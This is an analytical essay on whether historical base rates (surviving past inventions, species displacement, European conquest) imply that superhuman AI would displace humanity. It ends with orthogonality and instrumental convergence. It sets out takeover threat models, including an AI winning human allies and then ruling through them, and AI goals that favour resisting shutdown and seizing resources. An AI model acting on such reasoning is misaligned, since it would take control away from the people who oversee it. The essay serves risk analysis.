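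He also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen life on Earth end, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she can reasonably treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A person on Earth can know all the same facts about the planet's history. The two differ only in knowing which of them they are, and it's hard to see how that could bear on how often fatal eruptions happen.

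The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar objection using a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Observers who see a blue sky tend to have had unusually few catastrophes. But once they have counted the catastrophes, they can learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

There is still room for disagreement. Someone who knows that they are a person but not which one might give themselves a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in a world of 10 people, and a 1 in 100 chance in a world of 100. Learning that they are Jacob would then favour the smaller world by a factor of 10, and similar reasoning could favour histories in which humanity dies out early. Thomas replies that, on this view, even our estimate of a coin's bias could depend on how many people exist as a result of each flip. He would rather keep the ordinary reasoning about coins. This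 seems right, so the clean record does count in favour of the technology default, but only weakly when it contains just 7 or 80 inventions.

### Near misses and lesser disasters

People who still worry about observer selection can look for evidence from events they would have survived. For natural hazards, astronomers can, for example, count exploding stars in other galaxies, which are too far away to have killed us.

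Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, found cleverer evidence in the age of the Earth. If cosmic events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since later ones would rarely last long enough to produce any. But the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas thinks they didn't need this argument. His simpler calculation, which treats survival as ordinary evidence, gives a limit of one every 4.5 billion years.

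We can't watch other civilisations invent things, so to estimate the risks of technology, we have to rely on near misses and lesser disasters. The nuclear bombs that fell on North Carolina in 1961 and the false alarm Petrov dealt with in 1983 are useful because people survived to record them. If we know how often such incidents happen and how likely each is to end in catastrophe, we can multiply the two to estimate the risk.

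A long list of near misses suggests that things often go wrong, but also that people are fairly good at surviving them. In a more general version of their model, Ćirković and colleagues start with uniform priors on how often disasters happen and how often they are fatal. Their formula implies that after k survived disasters, the expected chance that the next one is fatal is 1/(k + 2). This is 50% with no disasters on record and 10% after eight.

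Smaller disasters are harder to use, because we have to extrapolate from thousands of deaths, or far fewer, to billions. Freitas-Groff cites research on bioterrorism which implies that an attack has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, if death tolls follow a power law (a pattern in which larger tolls become rarer at a steady rate). He also extrapolated from reported AI incidents. His estimates of the annual chance of 8 billion deaths ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000, depending on the curve he used, and none of the curves passed a test of fit. At most a few dozen of the incidents involved AI systems killing people, and all of those systems were far less capable than superhuman AI.

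### What it would take to reach one in a million

Some sceptics would like the record to show that the risk of extinction is negligible, say one in a million. This would take 499,999 threatening inventions, all of them harmless, with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, or 999,998 with the uniform prior. Even reaching 0.12%, the sceptical forecasters' figure for existential catastrophe by 2100, would take about 416 with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior.

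Bayes factors let us compare extinction rates without choosing a prior. Suppose we accept a generous count of 80 threatening inventions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, a clean record was almost certain. If each had a 10% chance, a clean record had only about a 0.02% chance. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of more than 4,000, which is strong evidence against a 10% risk per invention. But it is only weak evidence for a one-in-a-million risk over a 1% risk (a factor of about 2.2) or a one-in-a-thousand risk (about 1.08).

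Counting years rather than inventions makes the record look much longer. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) formula turns this into a risk of about 2.5 in a million per year. But for nearly all of that time, the main threats were natural, such as volcanoes and asteroids, and superhuman AI did not exist at any point.

People can be much more confident than this about a new kind of umbrella, because they know how umbrellas work and can't think of any way for one to kill everyone. To be equally confident about superhuman AI, they would need a similar argument, such as that it could never get the means to kill everyone, or that someone would always be able to stop it. That argument would have to be extremely reliable. If there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, and the 0.6% rate from 80 harmless inventions applies in that case, the risk is already about 60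 in a million.

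## More capable species displacing less capable ones

No invention in that record could outthink its makers. People looking for a precedent in which one party outthinks another usually turn to biology, where humans came to outthink every other species. In the AI debate, the argument that displacement is the default usually starts with gorillas, though it also draws on conquest between human societies.

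### From gorillas to a second species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since some animals are stronger or have sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans could likewise come to depend on a superintelligent machine. In a 2015 talk, he asked why the chimpanzees and the Neanderthals hadn't switched humanity off. His answer, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, was that humans are "an intelligent adversary" and can see threats coming.

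The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He defined it as whether humans can maintain "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The name refers to what happened to gorillas. According to a 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times, their ancestors happened to give rise to the human lineage about 10 million years ago, and it later pushed the gorillas aside.

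In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) turned the analogy into an argument with separate premises, which he called the "second species" argument. He thinks there is a significant chance that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with ours, and they will gain control of humanity's future.

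*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith reduced it to one premise, that advanced AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth and more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He still uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

These versions often don't separate the claim that the more capable species gains control from the claim that the less capable species then suffers or dies out. Ngo's last premise covers only control, while AI Impacts' summary adds that the future will lose most of its value. Gorillas show why the difference matters, since humans have both harmed and protected them. Humans have destroyed much of their forest, and both gorilla species are critically endangered. But the number of mountain gorillas has grown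 from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, because people guard them and even treat their injuries.

### The large animals that died out

Freitas-Groff looked for data on what happens when a much more intelligent species appears. His most alarming figures are for megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, giant ground sloths and giant kangaroos. According to his source, about 50% of megafauna species and 67% of genera (groups of closely related species) died out after humans arrived, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago.

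Researchers still argue about how many of these losses humans caused. The last ice age ended during the same period. In North America, people spread across the continent just as the climate changed abruptly, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Archaeologists have found few sites where people clearly killed the animals that died out. Some species in northern Eurasia declined as their grassland shrank.

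The wider pattern suggests that humans were responsible. Most of these animals' lineages had survived earlier ice ages and warm periods without comparable losses. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them. The clearest case is New Zealand, where people settled around 1300. The moa, a group of flightless birds, some of them giant, went extinct within about two centuries, without any great change in the climate. Humans probably caused most of the losses in some places and finished off weakened populations in others. If humans were responsible for only half of the losses overall, the 50% would fall to 25%.

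Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because they were almost as capable as we are. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Nobody knows whether modern humans were individually more intelligent. Their larger social networks may have given them an advantage, or Neanderthals may have been too few to survive a run of bad luck. The two groups also interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. The displacement default fits this case reasonably well, and if it applies, a small advantage was enough to displace a species.

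Large animals did worse than most. About 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species died out after humans arrived. For mammals of every size, Freitas-Groff uses a projection from their current conservation status, in which 15.9% of species disappear within 100 years. It isn't obvious which group humans belong in. Most adults weigh more than 45 kg, a common threshold for megafauna. Humans also breed slowly, and slow breeding is a large part of why hunters could wipe out big animals. But people live on every continent and can eat almost anything, like rats, which have benefited greatly from human expansion.

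### Which species to count

In all of these figures, humans are the only newcomer counted. But other apes and monkeys are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. He therefore also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (eight, including humans) and by the number of primate species (about 450) to get the average loss per species in each group.

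| Class of newcomer | Megafauna species lost | Large and medium mammals lost | All mammal species, projected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% | 34% | 15.9% |
| Average of 8 great apes | 6.25% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of 450 primates | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.04% |

Someone who starts from the top left of this table would put the chance of extinction at about 1 in 2, while someone who starts from the bottom left would put it at about 1 in 900. They agree about every extinct animal and differ only in which newcomers they count. That choice changes the answer by a factor of 450, whereas the dispute over climate might change it by a factor of two or so.

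The bottom row is hard to defend as a default for superhuman AI, because we shouldn't expect something that outthinks the best humans to have the effects of an average lemur. But using humans alone is also a problem, since the 50% is based on many victims and only one species that displaced them. This is a bit like estimating how often planes crash from the share of passengers who died in one crash.

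Laplace's rule of succession shows roughly how little we can infer from one case. If k out of n earlier newcomers gained control, the rule gives the next one a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of doing so. Humans are the only primates that gained control, so the chance is 2/3 if we count humans alone, 2/10 if we count all great apes, and 2/452, or about 0.4%, if we count all primates. So even the claim about control, where the default seems strongest, depends on which species we count.

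Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AI would act. The megafauna took tens of thousands of years to disappear, so an AI that worked at the pace of a biological species would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. He also tried measuring time by computation, comparing how much AI systems might perform with how much human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions. By that measure, the whole effect could occur within 50 years. The weighted average of all his species estimates over 50 years was 6.7%, with individual estimates ranging from zero to 67%.

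Control is harder to measure than extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, or about 15% of the Earth's surface, and wildlife populations have fallen by an average of 69% since 1970. But people and their domesticated animals make up only about 4% of animal biomass (the total weight of living animals) and 0.016% of all biomass. Neither land use nor biomass reflects how much control people have over gorillas, whose forests survive only if people leave them standing.

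### Rats, goats and snakes

Invasive species provide many more newcomers to study. Sailors and settlers have taken rats, cats, goats and other mammals to islands around the world, often with terrible results for the birds. In the data Freitas-Groff uses, each species of mammal predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it.

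Freitas-Groff includes invasive animals because they suddenly bring new abilities into an ecosystem, as an AI might, though they aren't necessarily more intelligent than the species they displace. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The snake could climb to their nests, and the birds had evolved without such a predator, so it almost certainly didn't need to outthink them.

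The contrast between predators and herbivores suggests that the harm depends heavily on what the newcomer needs. Rats eat birds' eggs and chicks. Goats eat plants, which can still ruin a bird's habitat, but this apparently happened too rarely to show up in the data. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a similar point about AI in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, predicting conflict if two species want the same thing and only one can have it. An AI might not want the same things as humans, but the usual reason to expect that it would is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

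Sharing resources doesn't always lead to extinction either. Freitas-Groff mentions competitive exclusion, an ecological theory that two similar species can't coexist. He notes that it resembles some arguments about AI, but the theory doesn't seem to have much empirical support.

### Whether intelligence was the cause

The gorilla argument assumes that humans gained control because they were more intelligent. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them in any sense.

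In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that they know of no case, apart from those involving humans, in which one species drove a less intelligent one to extinction. They give an example of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere. This probably contributed to a mass extinction that killed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

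This is a good argument against any general law that the more intelligent species wins. It's less reassuring about AI, because the plants killed other species without hunting them or planning anything. It also doesn't refute the analogy with humans. Its defenders can reply that intelligence gives a species little control until it passes some threshold, beyond which the species can build up knowledge and make plans that other animals can't counter. Chimpanzees never passed this threshold, so mice had little to fear from them, but superhuman AI would start above it. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking his figures are too low for AI, since absolute intelligence probably matters as well as relative intelligence.

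In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) accepts that humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees did not, but argues that it can be crossed only once. Humans have symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, and chimpanzees have neither. An AI could have better physics than ours, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some physics. Vinding adds that culture contributed as much to this step as biology did. Early humans probably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but had no one to teach them.

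Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wider than the gorilla comparison suggests. In the standard rating system, an early beginner has about 300 points, and the best human in history reached 2,882. He cites estimates that a perfect machine would have around 3,600. The gap between the beginner and the champion is more than three times the gap between the champion and the perfect machine.

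But the smaller gap is enough to decide who wins. According to Vinding, a player rated 700 points below their opponent has a winning percentage of around 1.5%. The world's best player understands chess far better than a chimpanzee understands politics, but would still lose almost every game to a perfect machine. If competition between humans and AI worked similarly, people might understand quite well how they were losing control and still be unable to stop it.

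Vinding's better objection, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, is that thinking well is different from getting things done. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans, but they have nothing like human power over the world. Humans also had nimble hands, upright posture and vocal cords, and Vinding thinks that lacking even one of these would have left them almost completely incapable. He adds that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and the energy supply would be no larger. He concludes that the usual arguments don't show that the chance of an AI improving itself until it can overpower civilisation is higher than about one in a thousand.

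This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power, and it does explain why the pilot whale never gained the power humans have. But the whale had no hands and could not use anyone else's, whereas an AI system can start with much of what humans have written down and act through existing machines and people. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that human power comes mainly from groups with technology, though he adds that non-human agents can form groups and use technology too. Vinding's argument is strongest against the idea that a single machine will suddenly take over. It is less reassuring about millions of AI systems that already do most of the economy's work.

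### An AI that still needs people

Richards and colleagues identify three ways one species can wipe out another. It can compete for resources, hunt or overconsume the other species, or change the environment until the other species can't survive. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and raw materials. An AI can't physically hunt anyone, and it could use weapons of mass destruction on its own only if governments built weapons that allowed it. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

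They expect a superintelligent AI to notice that it needs people and to try to preserve them. They say humans are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to humans, so they think cooperation is much more likely than competition. This is a serious objection to predictions of human extinction in the near future, because an AI that killed everyone would soon run out of spare parts.

Humans depend on plants, but they have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the end of the last ice age. Their dependence protected plants in general, but not any particular forest. Similarly, an AI that needed some people to maintain its power stations might not need eight billion of them, and it would have no obvious reason to let people make the important decisions.

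Richards and colleagues also accept that AI could stop depending on people. If people fully automated mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centre construction, an AI might decide that humans were superfluous. They think such automation is a long way off, since robotics advances more slowly than software, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. They may be right about the timing, but companies have strong reasons to automate all of these things, and each step would also make the AI a little less dependent on people.

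Something like this happened to horses. Around 1915, the United States had more than 20 million horses and mules, because farms and cities couldn't function without them. Tractors and cars then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Owners bred fewer horses because they no longer needed them, without anyone setting out to get rid of them.

### Survival without freedom

Most species have survived humans so far. Even in the projection that Freitas-Groff uses, about 84% of mammal species will still exist in 100 years. This is evidence against the claim that the less capable species usually dies out. It is much weaker evidence about control, since most of the surviving mammals live where people haven't yet found a better use for the land.

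A few domesticated species have become very numerous. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, and more than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. But people choose where most farm animals live, whether they breed and when they die. Freitas-Groff's biomass figures count domesticated animals as part of the human share, which seems right, because cattle have multiplied under human control. Losing control doesn't have to be terrible for a species, since many dogs have good lives, though most chickens don't.

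How well the less capable species lives depends on what the more capable one wants. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith objects that the second-species story leaves out wonder, friendship and other possible relations between species. He describes one documentary in which a filmmaker befriends an octopus, and another about a man who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears until one of them killed and ate him. The filmmaker could safely be gentle because he had little to fear from the octopus, but the second man's gentleness didn't protect him from a stronger animal.

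### Rivals that people build

Perhaps the most important difference between humans and gorillas is that humans would be building their own rival. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did not steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Bostrom also grants this, writing that "we get to make the first move". Freitas-Groff gives this difference as a reason his figures might be too high.

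Domestication shows how much a designer can achieve. People turned wolves into dogs, which guard their owners and are often distressed when left alone. But people have only bred animals less capable and less intelligent than themselves, and they had thousands of years to remove aggressive dogs. Carlsmith also warns that control over how an AI is built may not be enough to get the results we want.

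None of the species in the megafauna or island data designed the newcomer that displaced it, so we can't use the data to estimate how much designing the newcomer helps a species avoid displacement. Someone who thinks it helps a lot could accept the whole gorilla argument and still expect humans to stay in charge. Carlsmith takes the comparison seriously, but in 2021 he estimated only about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He raised that estimate to more than 10% the following year.

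If displacement is the default, then it is an extraordinary claim that humans could keep lasting control over something more capable than themselves. Parasites are probably the closest thing to a precedent in nature. Some fungi make ants climb a plant and bite into it before they die, although the ant has a brain and the fungus doesn't. The fungus does this through a few very specific effects on the ant's body, which natural selection refined over millions of years while the ants changed slowly. People trying to control superhuman AI would have far less time to find something that works, and the AI might change much faster than ants do.

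## Conquest between human societies

People have also displaced other people. Unlike the extinctions of mammoths and moa, these cases resemble a conflict between humans and AI in that both sides could plan, negotiate and study the enemy. The two sides differed in technology, organisation and exposure to disease, but they belonged to the same species, so a biological gap in intelligence doesn't explain who won.

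### Mexico and Peru

In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire and its several million people. These figures come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo isn't a historian and worked from Wikipedia, but historians broadly agree on the outline. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him for several months.

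In 1520, Cortés's men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival in Tenochtitlan. The city rose up and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, while smallpox spread across the country. When Cortés began his final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. It would be almost as accurate to say that a Mexican alliance overthrew the Aztecs with Spanish help, except that the Spaniards ended up in charge and broke their treaties with the allies.

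Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro arranged to meet the winner, Atahualpa, then ambushed his retinue and captured him. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him, and afterwards ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Spain didn't complete the conquest until 1572.

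Nobody knows how many people lived in either empire before the conquest. Estimates for central Mexico range from about 5 million to 25 million. By the early seventeenth century only about 1 million remained, so the loss was between 80% and 96%. By one widely used estimate, Peru's population fell from 9 million to 600,000 in a century. Disease was the main killer, and war, famine and forced labour made the losses worse. Two of the deadliest Mexican epidemics began in 1545 and 1576, long after Cortés had won, so the death toll overstates how much disease helped him win.

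### Whether a small advantage was enough

Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to argue that an AI starting out in one laboratory would not have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquistadors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and knew little about the places they invaded. Their technology was better, but in his view not hugely better. They also fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

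Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Epidemics didn't help him, and his opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but this somewhat overstates his success, because he failed to take Aden that year and merchants could still ship spices through the Red Sea.

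Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all of this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably wouldn't have taken over Mexico. He attributes the rest to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the conquistadors had gained from experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas didn't know what had happened to the Aztecs.

In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. Someone in the discussion compared this to wealth, saying that the richest people aren't a million times cleverer or harder-working than average, but have enough of an edge to keep their wealth growing. On this model, once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest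 depends mostly on how much there is to conquer.

Matthew Barnett, among others, objected that disease was the decisive factor in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even if epidemics had cut the empires' strength by 90%, the invaders would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett didn't think strength falls in proportion to population, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to coordinate, and may hardly function.

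After writing down his predictions in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo read more history. He concluded that without the epidemic Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. Cortés had already ruled through Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. This is a fair answer to the claim that disease alone explains the conquest. But if his chance was only 10%, Cortés was lucky to win, and his victory is a poor basis for a default expectation.

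The size of the technological advantage is also disputed. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. The military historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2021) that the advantage was large. He thinks any one of horses, steel, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations would probably have been enough, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. If he is right, Mexico and Peru show what a large advantage can do, and only the Portuguese case shows that a small one is enough.

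The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched inland in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four are known to have survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent until the 1880s.

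### Where conquest failed or came late

The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that Europeans had no general military superiority until the industrial age. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, he thinks that outside the Americas, Europeans held little more than coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often with the permission of local rulers. The Portuguese and the Habsburgs spent huge sums on conquests in North Africa and got little for them. The Omanis captured Portuguese Mombasa in 1698, despite its European-style fortifications.

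Sharman disputes the theory that constant war made Europeans better at fighting, which then allowed them to conquer the world. The economic historian Philip Hoffman defends a version of this theory in Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, where he says that European rulers spent heavily on gunpowder weapons, fought with them constantly and copied one another's improvements. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the expeditions sent overseas didn't fight the way this theory describes. He thinks Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states.

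Sharman probably understates the European advantage at sea, which made Albuquerque's campaign possible. But his main point weakens the claim that a small advantage is usually enough for conquest. Europeans had small advantages over Asian powers for about 250 years, and for most of that time they traded, paid for permission and stayed near the coast. Disease also protected African societies. A forum post, *Why did Europe conquer the world?*, notes that the rush to colonise Africa took off only after large-scale manufacture of quinine, a malaria drug, began around 1850.

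Once the gap became large, most of the remaining societies lost their independence. By 1914, Europeans had at some point conquered about 84% of the world's land. The societies that stayed independent did so for different reasons.

- Japan had copied Portuguese guns in the sixteenth century and expelled the Portuguese in the seventeenth. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. It then rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines and defeated Russia in 1905. Hoffman, in *why did europe conquer the world*, calls it the only non-European power that would stand up to European forces, leaving aside the United States.
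- Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with about five times as many men. Italy came back in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.
- Siam (now Thailand) lay between British and French colonies. It gave up territory, control of its tariffs and the right to try British subjects in its courts. Britain and France let the rest survive, partly because each preferred a buffer to a shared border.

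All three had a functioning state and years to respond, and they could buy or copy the weapons that threatened them. Siam also benefited from having two strong neighbours that distrusted each other. But rivalry doesn't always protect the weaker party. Cortés and Pizarro both fought other Spaniards during their conquests and won anyway.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's posts objected that even the Spanish achieved little real control. Most people in the former empires went on living under local elites, and direct Spanish rule took generations to establish. Kokotajlo replied that people have been conquered once they can no longer throw the invaders out, even if the worst harm comes a century later. This fits the definition of disempowerment, which requires it to be permanent.

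By that test, much of Asia and Africa was not permanently disempowered, because colonies there regained their independence, most within about 30 years of the Second World War. Sharman therefore says that "Europeans didn't win in the end", and Kinkel, in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, suggests that European dominance may have been only a phase. Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia never got their countries back. Europeans settled there until they outnumbered the original inhabitants, whereas in India they were always a tiny minority who relied on Indian soldiers and officials.

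### Labour, land and the cost of conquest

Far more capable societies have often subjugated weaker ones, but have much less often exterminated them. Indigenous people survived the catastrophe in Mexico, and more than 20 million Mexicans now identify as Indigenous. Aboriginal Tasmanians came closer to extermination. British settlers arrived in 1803, and within about 30 years violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred, though their descendants still live in Tasmania.

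How conquered people fared seems to have depended largely on what the conquerors wanted. Spaniards wanted silver and tribute, so they needed people to supply both. They forced Andean villagers to work in the mines at Potosí, where many died, but they had no reason to want the workforce gone. Most British settlers in Tasmania and North America wanted land, and the people already living on it were in the way.

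Economists have a general argument for why a stronger party should prefer trade. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trading even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages of code or inspect 20 machines in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or inspect 1 machine. The AI gives up 5 pages of code for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only 1. If the AI instead gives the person 2 pages for each inspection, it ends up with 3 more pages than if it had done the inspection itself, and the person gets 2 pages for an hour's work instead of 1.

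So both sides do better by trading than by ignoring each other. But the stronger side might do better still by taking what the weaker side owns. Let W be the value of a person's labour to the AI, R the value to the AI of the land and energy that keep that person alive, and C the cost of seizing them. Even if the AI could keep everything the person produced, seizure would pay more whenever

R − C > W

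Suppose a person's labour is worth 10 a day and the resources they need are worth 50. Seizing those resources is then profitable unless it costs more than 40 a day. Once people's labour is worth less than the resources they need, trade doesn't protect them unless conquest is expensive enough. Low wages are a problem even without violence. Someone who owns land could rent it out and live well, but someone who owns nothing would have to buy food with 10 a day while AI systems bid 50 for the land that grows it.

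People would then depend on their property rights more than on their usefulness. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws could protect humans. Spanish law restrained the conquerors somewhat. In 1542, the Crown banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and limited the colonists' rights to their labour. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the Crown withdrew some of the limits. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Americans went on enforcing property law among themselves, but in 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

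Trade can also help a stronger party establish itself in another's territory. According to History News Network, the appeal of metal tools and weapons helped Europeans gain footholds on the east coast of North America, and competition for that trade let colonists play Indigenous nations off against one another.

### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo's point about allies transfers to AI better than the rest of his argument. He suggests we could imagine one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers, instead of a war between humans and robots. For this to happen, people would have to see a powerful AI as a useful ally against their rivals, as the Tlaxcalans saw Cortés, but the AI wouldn't need miraculous technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

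The advantage of experience carries over less well to AI. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have taken over a world before, though he thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. People today also have more warning than the Incas did, because they know what happened to the Aztecs and some of them spend their careers thinking about how an AI might try something similar.

Conquerors and conquered also shared the same biology, which probably makes the human record too reassuring. The Mapuche could learn to ride and the Japanese could copy guns because they had the same kind of minds and bodies as the people who brought the horses and guns. Humans can't learn to think as fast as a superhuman AI. They could use AI systems of their own, but then they would have to trust those systems.

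The role of disease in past conquests doesn't carry over directly to AI, since an AI would not bring infections by accident. It could cause an epidemic only by making or releasing a pathogen deliberately, and Barnett thinks that risk should be studied separately, without relying on precedents about strategy or weapons.

The analogy is weakest on motives. Conquistadors wanted gold, land, status and converts, which are unsurprising things for humans to want. The history of conquest can suggest what a more capable party might do if it wanted what we have, but not whether an AI would want it. A later essay, *cortes ai risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, acknowledges that comparing AI to Cortés assumes, among other things, that alignment has failed and that several AIs are competing.

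## Why goals chosen at random might be hostile

People who hold the random-goals default think that almost any goal would bring a sufficiently capable AI into conflict with humans, so we can predict the conflict without knowing the AI's goal.

### From any goal to a hostile one

The argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives examples of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, to dance the Macarena or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans fill one tiny circle, and warns against assuming that an AI would land anywhere near it. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover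 moral truths and act on them. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply that an AI is likely to want paperclips.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means suit almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Their lists of such means include staying in operation, protecting one's goals from change, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. For example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, and an AI whose goal is more paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone changes that goal. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it.

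According to the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, a superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. The post adds the important condition that we have no good reason to think training favours those goals.

If all of this is right, almost any goal would give an AI reason to take resources that people use and to stop people from switching it off, and hardly any goal would give it a reason to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares reach this conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect the AI to use the land, the energy and eventually the atoms for its own goal, without hating anyone.

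Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. In the same way, many different goals could make an AI perform well in training, and they expect it to end up with one nobody intended. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they offer no theory that data could refute.

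On this view, few possible goals would let humanity survive, so survival needs a special explanation. If one goal in 1,000 were safe and all were equally likely, the odds of a good outcome would start at 1 to 999. Bostrom is more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares, writing only that we can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

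Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an environment as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They then ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

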